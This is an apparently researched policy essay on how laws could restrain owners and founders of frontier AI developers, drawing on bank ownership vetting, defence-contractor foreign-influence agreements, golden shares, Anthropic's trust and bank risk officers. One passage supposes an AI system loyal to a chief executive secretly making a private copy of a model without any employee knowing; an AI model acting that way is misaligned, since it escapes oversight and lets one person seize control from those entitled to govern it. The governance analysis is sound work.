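Buyers have won government approval before by hiding who was behind them. In 1981 the Federal Reserve approved a group of Middle Eastern investors as buyers of a Washington bank group, later called First American, after receiving assurances that the Bank of Credit and Commerce International would not control it. The investors were fronts for that bank, as a 1992 report by Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown recounts, but this took about a decade to come out. A fund could similarly hide its ties to a foreign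 state when buying into an AI developer. To detect this, regulators would need to trace where the money came from and keep checking after approval.

Tests of managers can fail too. In 2010 Britain's financial regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital, and he told a parliamentary committee that it had £3 billion in assets when it had £47 billion. The Senior Managers Regime replaced the system that had approved him. These cases show that approval does not guarantee fitness, but not how many worse candidates were deterred from applying.

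### The founder who never buys control

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have controlled Meta and SpaceX from the start, so a rule that applies only to buyers would not have covered them. US bank law also exempts some existing owners. Anyone who has held 25 per cent of a bank's votes since 9 March 1979, or since the bank opened if that was later, can buy more shares without filing. But regulators still vet a bank's founders before it opens, because it needs a charter, whereas AI developers don't need one.

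A licence to train the most capable models would fill this gap if regulators had to approve everyone who controls the applicant. The requirement would have to cover existing developers from a fixed date, because exempting their founders would leave out the people who most need to be covered. It should also cover inheritance. Under the bank rules, heirs can take control without prior approval but must file with the regulator within 90 days. If such a rule applied to SpaceX, a regulator could examine Musk's heirs soon after they took control.

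Approval at the start is not enough, because an approved owner can later run out of money, fall under a foreign government's influence or begin using the company for their own ends. CFIUS generally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared unless it discovers a material misstatement or a breach of a security agreement. In UK financial law, by contrast, section 191A, *Objection by the appropriate regulator* (2013), lets a regulator object to a person's existing control on the same grounds as to a new acquisition. *Part XII Control Over Authorised Persons* requires the regulator to consider whether the person's influence is likely to harm the firm's "sound and prudent management". If the objection stands and the person keeps the shares, a court can order a sale.

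A law on frontier developers could require a review every few years, and sooner after specific events, such as a criminal charge or a large foreign loan to the controlling shareholder. Forced divestiture would work unusually well at SpaceX, because Musk's shares generally lose their extra votes when he sells them. But selling enough of them could take years, and suspending his votes would be faster and easier to reverse. The regulator would also need the power to remove him from his job, since the charter makes him hard to dismiss.

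### What governments proposed for AI in 2025 and 2026

The UK already requires government approval for changes in control of some AI developers. After a consultation from July to October 2025, the government decided to change its definition of the AI sector so that it covers fewer low-risk deals. Irwin Mitchell's *National Security and Investment Regime (NSI) Reforms* reports that the new definition would exclude consumer AI and ordinary business use, and would distinguish companies that develop AI from those that only use it. The wording will matter because frontier developers sell consumer chatbots built on the same models that raise security concerns. Ashurst reported that the changes were not yet law and that the government planned to bring them before Parliament later in 2026.

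In the United States, the Treasury launched a pilot programme in 2025 that collects detailed information from foreign investors before they propose a deal, so that CFIUS can review investors from allied countries faster. This moves CFIUS a little closer to vetting owners as well as transactions. The programme does not assess the fitness of a developer's existing founder or chief executive. Legislators who wanted such a fitness test would have to take it from financial law.

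### Objections

A government with the power to reject new owners could use it against its critics. "Integrity" and "national security" are both broad enough for officials to use as grounds for a politically motivated rejection, and a licence that must be renewed gives them a regular chance to demand favours. Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* limits this risk by allowing a regulator to object only on listed grounds or because information is missing, and by requiring it to disregard the economic needs of the market. In the United States, if the OCC rejects a bank's buyer, the buyer can have a hearing and then go to court. CFIUS is a worse model for this purpose because its reviews are confidential and courts cannot review the President's findings. An AI law should follow the bank rules here, with published reasons for decisions and a right of appeal to a judge.

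Approval rules also make takeovers slower and less certain, which can protect bad managers. A shareholder who wants to replace a reckless chief executive might have to wait months for permission to buy more shares. UK deals that ended in an order in 2025–26 took a median of 122 working days from notification. In the United States, lapses in government funding suspended deadlines in active CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in total. Similar delays could leave a developer short of money during a funding round, although an exemption for passive investors would prevent most of those delays.

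Experience requirements can also protect incumbents. If a regulator counts only years spent running a frontier developer, the few people who qualify will mostly come from existing companies. Regulators could judge integrity and outside ties strictly but accept experience from other fields. They should also hold the founders of existing companies to the same standard, since testing only newcomers would make current owners harder to challenge without making them any more fit.

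## Insulated boards at foreign-owned defence contractors

A government that distrusts a company's owner can block the purchase or force a sale. The US Defense Department often instead lets foreigners own companies that do secret military work, as long as American citizens it has approved keep the owner away from that work. The same arrangement could let a founder keep her shares in an AI company but take away her control of it. However, a founder who runs the company every day is harder to keep out than a foreign parent company.

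BAE Systems, Inc. supplies US forces with armoured vehicles and electronic warfare equipment, and it belongs to a British company, BAE Systems plc. The parent expects a say in its subsidiary's budget and products. But it has no right to see American secrets, and it could damage a weapons programme by underfunding it. The US Department of Defense wants the factories and the foreign capital without these risks.

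### When a company is under foreign influence

A US company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and it cannot get one while under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) unless it first takes steps that satisfy the government. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its classified work. The power can come from shares, a contract or influence over the choice of directors, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it.

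The FOCI test is wider than company law's idea of control. A foreign fund with 20 per cent of the votes and a board seat might well have the power the FOCI rule describes, even though Delaware law would not treat it as a controlling stockholder. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* also lists supplier relationships and overseas production among the connections that may create a risk.

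Officials weigh the company's record of obeying US law, any history of espionage against American targets, the sensitivity of the information and any foreign government ownership. If the foreign influence comes from a loan or a contract, the company can end the deal, find other income or separate the unit that does classified work. If it comes from ownership, the company needs one of five instruments.

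### The five instruments

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of US classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Section 117.11 of title 32 of the federal regulations sets out the instruments for contractors, and a companion section tells agencies how to apply them. From lightest to heaviest, they are:

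| Instrument | Foreign owner's position | Who sits on the board | What the owner keeps | What the government approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | Nobody for the owner | Its shares and votes | The resolution, which bars the owner from classified information and from posts that could influence classified work |
| Security control agreement | A minority holder with a right to a seat | The owner's representative and at least one outside director | A direct voice in the business | The agreement and the outside director |
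| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | Usually three outside directors, one or two company officers, and one or two representatives of the owner | A direct voice, but no board majority | The agreement, the outside directors and any access to the most secret information |
| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | Three proxy holders and any directors they elect | Legal title, profits and a veto over five major matters | The agreement and the proxy holders |
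| Voting trust | Effective ownership or control | Three trustees and any directors they elect | Profits and the same veto, but not legal title | The agreement and the trustees |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives examples of the lighter measures. A contractor needs only a board resolution if a British citizen holds 10 per cent of its votes and has no right to a board seat, but it needs a security control agreement if a Danish company holds 25 per cent and has a seat.

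Under a special security agreement, three outside directors have a majority on a board with one officer and one representative of the owner. If there are two of each, the outside directors have three of the seven votes. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) pointed out that the officers and the owner's representatives might combine to outvote them.

Companies under these agreements therefore need special permission to see "proscribed" information, which includes top secret material and nuclear weapons data. The government must decide that access is consistent with national security. For some categories, the agency that controls the information must also agree, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear data.

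Proxy agreements and voting trusts carry no such limit because the owner gives up its votes. The proxy holders or trustees can run the company without consulting the owner unless they want to sell a substantial part of its assets, pledge its stock, merge or reorganise it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. The company must also be able to survive without the owner's money. Officials told GAO that the choice between the two depends largely on tax.

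BAE Systems, Inc. operates under a special security agreement. Its past chairmen include Anthony Zinni, a retired Marine general, and Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security. Directors with such careers can stand up to a parent company, but they may not want to spend time on routine checks such as reviewing visitor logs.

### Daily operation and sanctions

Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens who live in the country, qualify for a security clearance and have had no previous involvement with the company or its owner. The owner selects them and the department approves them, according to GAO's 1996 audit. According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, they must act in what they believe are the company's best interests, in a way that is consistent with US national security.

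They and the directors who are cleared officers of the company form a Government Security Committee, which oversees classified and export-controlled work. The company's security officer advises the committee and attends its meetings. A technology control plan sets out how the company keeps foreigners away from technology they are not allowed to see. The *FOCI Action Plan* from DSS, DCSA's predecessor, required one wherever foreigners sat on the board. An electronic communications plan covers email, phone calls and video meetings with the owner. The committee decides how much notice the owner's staff must give before a visit.

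Each year the company reports on its compliance, and DCSA meets the committee to review the arrangement. The standard agreements expire after five years. If the company fails to protect classified information, the government can suspend or end its clearance. In 2005, a company with a suspended clearance could usually continue its existing classified contracts but could not win new ones.

### What auditors found

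In August 1994, 54 foreign-owned contractors had special security agreements, proxy agreements or voting trusts, and held classified contracts worth $5.4 billion. For its 1996 audit, GAO examined 13 of them and one company with a custom arrangement. It did not choose these companies at random, so they may not be typical.

The approved directors seemed actively involved in management and security at only two of the companies. They earned between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, usually for attending four meetings. When officials suggested they monitor the companies more closely, some refused because they had held important positions and thought such detailed work was not their role. At one proxy company, the board had not met in person for four years and the foreign parent had picked the chief executive.

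Other companies had directors who were less independent than the rules intended. At two, a proxy holder was also the chief executive. They were paid up to $50,000 a year to protect the government's interests and more than $100,000 to run the company. The parent of another proxy company rejected the company's strategic plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included more collaboration with the parent. Another company owed its owner more than the company was worth, so it depended on the owner no matter who voted the shares.

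Owners could also get what they wanted without access to classified information. At two companies with special security agreements, owners made managers hand over unclassified technology that the managers wanted to keep. One of those companies later competed for an Army contract against its owner, which was using the company's own technology.

In a more encouraging case, a company's president overruled a security officer who wanted a new safeguard. The officer complained to the outside directors, who ordered the company to adopt it and led managers to believe that the directors had proposed it. The board could restrain the president because the officer trusted it enough to speak up.

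GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) found that the government relied heavily on companies to report their own foreign ties. One contractor took 21 months to report a subcontract with a foreign company. Another hired a foreign national as president, and officials learned of it nine months later from the company's website. A foreign-owned contractor appears to have had access to classified information for at least six months before it adopted any protective measure. Some field offices rarely suspended a clearance if the contractor was cooperating. The Department of Defense disagreed with GAO's conclusions and said its process was adequate.

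Staffing has remained a problem. DCSA is responsible for more than 12,500 facilities, and official guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. According to GAO's 2026 audit, the agency completed only about a third of the required reviews in 2023, and it completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025. Officials said they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. In 2023 DCSA proposed hiring 436 more people. The department had not adopted any of its proposals by September 2025, although the agency's industrial security staff grew by 76 that year.

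The department's inspector general found a different weakness. The policies for decisions on proscribed information defined what a decision required but did not clearly divide roles and responsibilities, according to Inside Defense's *Key Issues GAO on F-35 SLCM-N program office PrSM funding*.

None of this establishes how often foreign owners obtained secrets. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1990) reported that defense officials knew of no leak connected to a special security agreement, but that most of the current and former officials interviewed still thought the policy inadequate. The 1996 audit did not examine whether anyone had gained unauthorised access. DCSA recorded 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025, but that figure covers all cleared contractors, and most cases involved classified information on the wrong computer system. The record shows that many boards were passive,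 but there is no comparison between insulated and American-owned companies to show how much protection the system gives.

### What could replace the clearance

An AI developer that wants classified contracts already has to follow these rules. But a founder who disliked them could turn down classified work and sell to consumers and companies instead, whereas a defence contractor may lose most of its business if it loses its clearance.

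The department may soon use ordinary contracts as leverage too. DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026) describes a proposal to apply FOCI checks to unclassified defence contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. CODSIA (2026), a group of defence trade associations, supported the aim of protecting national security and sensitive data. The proposal would reach tens of thousands of contractors, but AI developers usually sell their models as commercial products or services, which it exempts. A developer could also avoid the checks by declining the contract.

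A licence to train frontier models would be better leverage because every frontier developer would need one. The regulator would need a sanction it was willing to use, since closing a major AI company would hurt its customers and staff. It could adapt the partial suspension used for contractors, allowing a developer to keep serving customers with its existing models but barring it from training or releasing new ones until it complied.

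This would still be weaker than suspending a clearance, because the government decides who may see classified information and can stop sharing it, whereas a developer makes and owns its models. A founder who had taken a copy of a model would keep it after the regulator suspended the licence. The regulator would need a power to secure the models, along with penalties for anyone who removed them.

### Who would approve the directors

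DCSA has a clear reason to oppose a foreign parent that wants American secrets. It is less suited to judging who should restrain an American founder, because it answers to a defence secretary whom the president appoints, and a president might want to control the company himself. An independent regulator that had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court would be a safer choice.

A security clearance would also be a poor test for directors of an AI company, because it helps show whether someone can keep secrets, not whether they are willing to challenge a founder and understand the models well enough to know when to do so. The rule against previous involvement would be hard to apply in an industry where experts often move between a few developers. The law could instead bar people who own the company's shares, worked there recently or do business with its founder.

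Directors should have to do more than attend four meetings a year. In a 1993 government survey described in the 1996 audit, the most successful directors had set up their own procedures for monitoring the company, and those who relied mainly on its managers did worse. An AI developer's outside directors would need their own staff and direct access to the company's logs. The law should also set minimum controls, because when contractors negotiated rules for visits from their owners, their lawyers used each concession as the starting point for the next agreement, and the controls became looser over time.

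### A founder who is also chief executive

This arrangement would need little change to cover an outside investor in an AI developer. If a foreign fund bought a fifth of the developer and received a board seat, a security control agreement could add an outside director, keep the fund's representative away from the AI models and log the fund's contact with engineers. The same arrangement could separate a developer from its founder's other companies.

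An insulated board is much less suited to restraining a chief executive than a foreign parent. A technology control plan can exclude a parent company in London, but a chief executive needs to talk to the engineers and usually needs to know what the models can do. BAE Systems, Inc. can also separate its secret programmes from the business decisions in which its parent has a say. At an AI developer, the most dangerous model may also be the main product, so directors who controlled access to it would influence almost every important business decision.

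Insulation could still take away the votes that protect a chief executive. If three proxy holders voted Elon Musk's SpaceX shares, he would keep the profits and a veto over mergers, but they would control the Class B votes that the company's charter requires for his dismissal. They could then replace the board and remove him. Until they did, he would have all the access his job gave him.

A law could make controlling founders choose between managing the company and voting their shares, without requiring them to sell any. A founder who stayed as chief executive would hand her votes to proxy holders, while one who kept her votes would leave management and accept a board like the one in a special security agreement.

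Supporters of this approach can argue that it relies on legal tools that the government already uses and foreign companies have accepted for decades. It also separates the right to profit from the power to give orders more precisely than a cap on votes or a forced sale does. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator could inspect them far more often than DCSA inspects its 12,500 facilities.

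But the rules work best when the person they restrain is outside the company and the managers inside are trustworthy. When a chief executive tries to capture the company, the person to restrain is one of those managers. If she ordered a private copy of a model, the outside directors would depend on a security officer to tell them, and she might be able to dismiss that officer. The law could require the committee's consent to the dismissal, but that would not help if an AI system loyal to her made the copy and no employee knew.

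Founders would also have a stronger complaint than foreign buyers do. A foreign company knows the conditions before it buys a US contractor and can decide not to buy. A law for existing AI developers would take voting rights from founders who built their companies under different rules, perhaps without any evidence that they had misused their power. Such a law seems easier to justify if it applies to everyone who controls a frontier developer, because officials could not then single out founders they disliked.

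## Directors and vetoes that shareholders do not control

At a foreign-owned defence contractor, the owner selects the outside directors and the government approves them. Lawmakers could instead let someone other than the owners choose directors, or let someone who owns almost none of a company veto some of its decisions. Governments have tried both, at companies including railways and steelmakers. Anthropic, which began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, has voluntarily let a trust with no financial stake in the company elect most of its board.

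### Choosing directors and vetoing decisions

Whoever chooses directors gains some influence over everything the board does, including its choice of chief executive, but the directors decide for themselves once appointed. A veto gives more certain power over a much narrower set of decisions. Its holder can stop a merger if the veto covers mergers, but cannot stop decisions it doesn't cover or make the company do anything.

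A public-interest director is chosen by someone other than the shareholders or has a legal duty to represent the public. Trustees choose trust-appointed directors. Employee directors represent the workforce, and staff usually elect them. The veto is usually a golden share, which a government normally holds.

### Presidential appointees

Congress subsidised the Union Pacific railroad with land and bonds, and in 1864 it gave the President five of the 20 seats on the board. His appointees could not own the company's stock. At least one sat on every committee, and they reported to the Secretary of the Interior. Meanwhile, company insiders were overpaying Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they owned, to build the line. James Brooks, a congressman and government director, obtained Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name. The House of Representatives censured him in 1873 after an inquiry.

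Congress tried again in 1962 with Comsat, a private company that ran communications satellites. The President appointed three of its 15 directors, but the statute did not specify how their job differed from the other directors'. Herman Schwartz, a law professor who examined both companies in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965, doubted that such directors did much good.

The US President appointed five of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, each for about a year. The company's regulator reported in 2006 that managers had manipulated its accounts and that the board had failed to keep itself informed or act independently of the chairman, Franklin Raines. The regulator had concluded in an earlier report on Freddie Mac, which had the same kind of board, that presidential appointees usually served too briefly to play a meaningful role. President George W. Bush stopped filling the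 seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008.

These directors were always a minority, and they often lacked a clear job or enough time to learn one. Their record is therefore a poor guide to what a majority with its own staff could do. But it does suggest that a board seat and access to board papers are not enough, since the Union Pacific's government directors had both.

### Whom a director serves

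A director owes her duty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, not to whoever appointed her. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that people who sit on two boards owe full loyalty to both companies, even when the companies' interests conflict. English law is similar. In a 1990 appeal from New Zealand, the Privy Council held that directors whom a bank had nominated to another company's board had to ignore the bank's wishes when acting as directors.

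This rule helps against capture because a public-interest director may not simply carry out a president's orders. But unless the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), the rule also requires her to put the shareholders' interests first, like every other director. A statute that put public-interest directors on ordinary boards would also need to change their duties.

Confidentiality creates a similar problem. Delaware courts generally let a director who represents an investor share the board's information with that investor. A director who represents the public, but whom the public cannot instruct, has no obvious recipient for that information, so the law would have to name one, such as a regulator.

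### Employee directors in Germany

German companies have two boards. A supervisory board appoints and oversees the management board, which runs the business. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, employees and unions fill half the seats on the supervisory board. The shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers generally fill a third of the seats.

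Most research on these directors concerns their economic effects. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid estimated in 2004 that companies where workers had half the seats traded at a 31 per cent discount to those where workers had a third. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining isolated the effect better by comparing companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform, which removed the one-third requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for older ones. In 2021 they reported little effect on wages and somewhat more investment where workers had seats. Employee directors do not seem to ruin companies, at least when they are in the minority.

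There is less evidence that employee directors stop misconduct. They held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony held two more, during the years when the company sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Researchers and regulators in the United States exposed the fraud in 2015. Employee directors might do better at an AI company if engineers told them about a founder's private copy of a model. But they would have the same interest in a high share price as other staff, and they would stop being useful if AI systems replaced the engineers.

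### Golden shares in Britain and the EU

British governments in the 1980s kept golden shares in many of the companies they privatised, mainly to prevent foreign takeovers. But in 1989 the government gave up its veto over Jaguar so that Ford could buy the company. It still has a golden share in BAE Systems plc, the parent of the American contractor. That share prevents any foreign holder from having more than 15 per cent of the votes and requires the chief executive to be a British citizen.

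The EU's Court of Justice restricted such shares because they can discourage investors from other member states. In 2002 it ruled against France's share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, which required a minister's approval for large purchases of the company's stock but set no specific criteria for refusing it. On the same day it upheld Belgium's shares in two gas companies, because the minister could oppose only listed decisions, such as the sale of pipelines, and had to act within a short deadline, give reasons and defend the decision in court if it was challenged. In 2003 the court rejected Britain's argument that its share in the airport company BAA was only a matter of private company law.

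The *Volkswagen* case, C-112/05, concerned similar powers without a golden share. A 1960 law capped any shareholder's votes at 20 per cent. It also required a majority of more than 80 per cent for decisions that normally needed 75 per cent, so Lower Saxony's stake of about 20 per cent was enough to block them. The law let the federal government and Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board. Germany argued that the law protected workers and small shareholders. The court ruled in 2007 that Germany had not shown why these measures were necessary.

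Germany then repealed the cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80 per cent rule. The European Commission sued again and lost in 2013, because the court had objected to that rule only in combination with the cap. Lower Saxony still has its blocking minority. So a government can keep a veto through an ordinary minority stake if the threshold for important decisions is high enough.

### The US Steel share

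President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel in June 2025 after it agreed to give the US government a golden share. Without the written consent of the President or someone he designates, US Steel may not:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or reincorporate abroad
- reduce or delay promised investments
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- close or idle certain plants before agreed dates
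- make certain acquisitions or changes in where it buys materials

The government can also appoint one independent director. The company's charter gives the consent rights to Trump by name while he is President and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

The government used the share within three months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would invoke the share, and the company reversed its decision. The government did not need to issue a formal veto, so outsiders who count vetoes will underestimate how much a golden share affects a company.

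An AI version of the veto could cover the transfer of a model abroad, the sale of the company and the removal of safeguards. Officials could then block a foreign buyer, but a president could also use the power to get favours from the company. The Belgian conditions would make this harder, because officials would have to give a judge reasons for a veto and could not easily justify one based on a grudge. The conditions would not prevent pressure through a telephone call like Lutnick's, because a judge would have no decision to review.

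### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known attempt by a frontier developer to take the choice of directors away from investors. Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, set up the trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares successive drafts of the prospectus and notes that the first had no special share for the founders, but a later draft added one.

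The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes the company's share structure at listing. The trust's single Class T share entitles it to elect four of the seven directors. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Neither share carries a right to profits. Public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes. (At OpenAI, by contrast, Class N stock carries the right to appoint the directors.) Class E shares give employees other than the founders votes on a few special matters.

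Issuing more Class A stock cannot dilute the Anthropic founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote, as it can the voting power of ordinary dual-class shares. Each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says they could give away 98 per cent and keep their voting power.

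No single founder has this power. According to Financial Express, the Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, in which each of the seven founders has one vote, so any four can direct it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, would need two others. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares, so the public's preference decides. This protects Anthropic against one rogue founder much better than SpaceX's charter protects SpaceX, where Elon Musk can outvote everyone else.

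| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Four of the seven directors | The trust, though one seat has a different rule |
| The other three directors | The founders, if four of them agree |
| Hiring or dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| A merger | The board proposes it and the founders can approve or block it |
| Overruling the trust | The founders and employees together |

The first and last rows draw on the AI newsletter thezvi, which concluded from the prospectus that founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust. The rows on the chief executive and mergers follow from ordinary Delaware law.

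### If the trust and the founders disagree

If the trust wanted Dario Amodei dismissed and the other founders wanted him to stay, the trust could not dismiss him itself. The directors it elects would not have to dismiss him at its request either, because their duties are to the company. But IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the trust can generally remove these directors as well as elect them, so it could replace them until it had four who agreed, enough to outvote the other three. The founders' 50.1 per cent would not help them at this stage, because the Class F share carries no vote on the trust's directors.

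If the different rule for one of the trust's seats let the founders keep an ally there, the trust would have only three reliable votes out of seven and could not dismiss anyone without votes from other directors.

The founders could also act against the trust, but they would need the employees to join them in overruling it. They could not abolish the Class T share with their majority alone, because Delaware law would give that class its own vote on the charter amendment. According to thezvi, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so early employees with large holdings probably have the most influence.

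Anthropic's trust is a reasonable defence against one executive but a weak one against the whole leadership. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's founders and staff were similarly united against the trust, it would probably lose. It would have a much better chance if the founders were divided, or if employees had discovered what the chief executive had done.

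A vacancy can weaken the trust without anyone overruling it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a director elected by the trust resigned in May 2026 and the seat was still empty in early October. This left three directors elected by the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He could not have saved his own job this way, but he might have won other votes because the trustees had not filled the seat.

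### After the founders, and who chooses the trustees

The founders' power ends if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450-day transition, the company cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. KSL reports that the board then divides into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. This slows any attempt to replace them. Without the Class F and Class E shares, the trust would be the most powerful body in the company.

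The choice of trustees would then matter even more. Anthropic has said that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. If they decide by majority, someone who won over three of the five could choose most of the board without buying a share. At listing, the trust had four members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They seem hard to bribe, but thezvi doubts that they amount to an AI safety body. In October, loops pointed out that the trust agreement was not public and might contain further rules on selecting trustees or dissolving the trust.

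The share structure also leaves the board open to commercial pressure. A foreign fund that bought every Class A share would get only 49.9 per cent of the general votes, but a supplier could influence the board without any votes by threatening to withhold chips. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

### Guardians who do too much

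EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a summary of a paper with the same title, warns that trustees and independent directors may defy investors, whereas critics usually worry that they will give in. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and let the Israeli company sell the ice cream permanently.

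The paper counts OpenAI's 2023 board among these directors, because firing Sam Altman nearly destroyed the business and failed to achieve what the board wanted. It concludes that people who answer to nobody and have no financial stake can be worse than useless. It argues that this risk may explain why Anthropic's designers gave a large majority of investors the power to fire the trustees.

Two failures are too few to show how often guardians make things worse. Both groups also lost because others could bypass their decisions. Unilever could supply the Israeli company over the directors' objections, and OpenAI's staff could follow Altman to Microsoft. A law could make the guardians much harder to override, but their mistakes would then do more damage, which is a good reason to let them veto only a short list of decisions.

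### What a statute could require

If the President chose the public-interest directors at frontier developers, a president who wanted to capture a company could put allies on its board. Trustees who elect their own successors avoid this problem but answer to nobody. A statute could split the choice among, for example, an independent regulator, a scientific academy and the employees. Each would appoint one director for a single six-year term, with the terms ending in different years. Anyone who wanted to control all three directors would have to win over all three groups and wait years for the seats to open.

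Like any outside director, these directors need staff and access to logs. They should also have the right to question engineers without a manager present, and be free to report a suspected crime or an unlawful order to the regulator. Before its shares were listed, Anthropic already had to give its trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. A statute could require every frontier developer to give such notice, and to give it to the public-interest directors too.

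Shareholders should not be able to remove these directors, or a founder with a majority of the votes could dismiss them. But if the body that appoints them could dismiss them at will, they would become its agents. The statute could instead allow removal only after misconduct or incapacity is proved before a judge, and let the judge suspend a director while the case is pending.

Like Comsat's presidential appointees, three directors on a board of nine could object to a decision but not stop it. Giving them a majority would put them in charge of prices, pay and products, which they were not chosen to manage. A better design would keep them in the minority but require two of the three to consent to a few decisions, such as copying a frontier model outside the company's secure systems, giving anyone exclusive rights to it or removing safeguards at a government's request. Delaware law already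 lets a charter give some directors more voting power than others, so companies could try this before any statute required it.

The law must also settle what happens when the directors cannot agree or a seat is empty. For a decision on the list, the safe default is for the company to wait. But the company should never need consent to shut down a model or repair a security flaw, because a deadlock over either could be as dangerous as a bad decision. The law should set a deadline for filling empty seats, after which a court could appoint a temporary director.

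If a founder ordered a private copy of a model, the engineers would have a legal reason to refuse until two public-interest directors agreed. If the government ordered the company to remove its safeguards, those directors could ask a court whether the order was lawful before the company obeyed. A foreign investor who gained influence gradually would be harder to stop, because the directors might see it happening but have no single decision to veto.

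## Risk committees and chief risk officers at banks

Outside directors can only object to things they know about, and at most companies they get their information from the managers they are supposed to watch. Large US banks must give their directors a second source, a chief risk officer (CRO), who measures the bank's risks independently of the people who take them. The CRO reports to a committee of the board as well as to the chief executive. At an AI developer, a CRO could tell directors that the founder had ordered a private copy of a model. But a CRO helps little if the board ignores her reports or lets the founder dismiss her.

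### Why bank law reaches into the boardroom

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $92 of insured deposits and $8 of shareholders' money. Its managers can make a bet with even odds of gaining $20 or losing $30, so it loses $5 on average. If the bet succeeds, the shareholders' stake is worth $28. If it fails, the bank has $70 left to repay $92 of deposits. The shareholders lose their $8 and the deposit insurer pays the missing $22. The expected value of the shareholders' stake therefore rises from $8 to

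0.5 × $28 + 0.5 × $0 = $14

while the insurer expects to lose $11. Insured depositors have little reason to object, since they get their money back either way. A failure can also spread if customers of similar banks panic, or if troubled banks sell the same assets and push down their price.

Directors who loyally served the shareholders might approve this bet, so giving shareholders more power would not protect the public. After the financial crisis, Congress instead required the Federal Reserve to impose stricter standards on large banking groups to protect the country's financial stability. This requirement is in Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, codified as *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*. The standards cover capital and cash reserves, as well as how the board oversees risk.

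### The committee and the CRO

Under section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, a publicly traded bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets must have a risk committee. At least one member must have experience managing risk at large, complex firms. The Federal Reserve decides how many members must be independent directors. It also added the requirement for a chief risk officer in its Regulation YY, since the statute does not mention one.

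The Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) covers holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, and the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* is a nearly identical version of the regulation for larger ones. The risk committee's only job must be overseeing risk. It must meet at least once a quarter, keep records of its decisions and report directly to the full board.

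The committee's chair cannot have worked for the company in the past three years or be a close relative of a recent executive officer. The chair must also meet a stock exchange's standard of independence, even if the company's shares are not listed, so a similar rule could cover privately held AI developers. Regulation YY does not apply these tests to the committee's other members.

Regulation YY requires the chief risk officer (CRO) to have managed risk at large, complex financial firms. She oversees the company's risk limits, tells the risk committee about weaknesses and new risks, and reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. Her pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks, so a bonus based on trading profits would be hard to defend. The regulation does not specify who can dismiss her or how soon the company must replace her.

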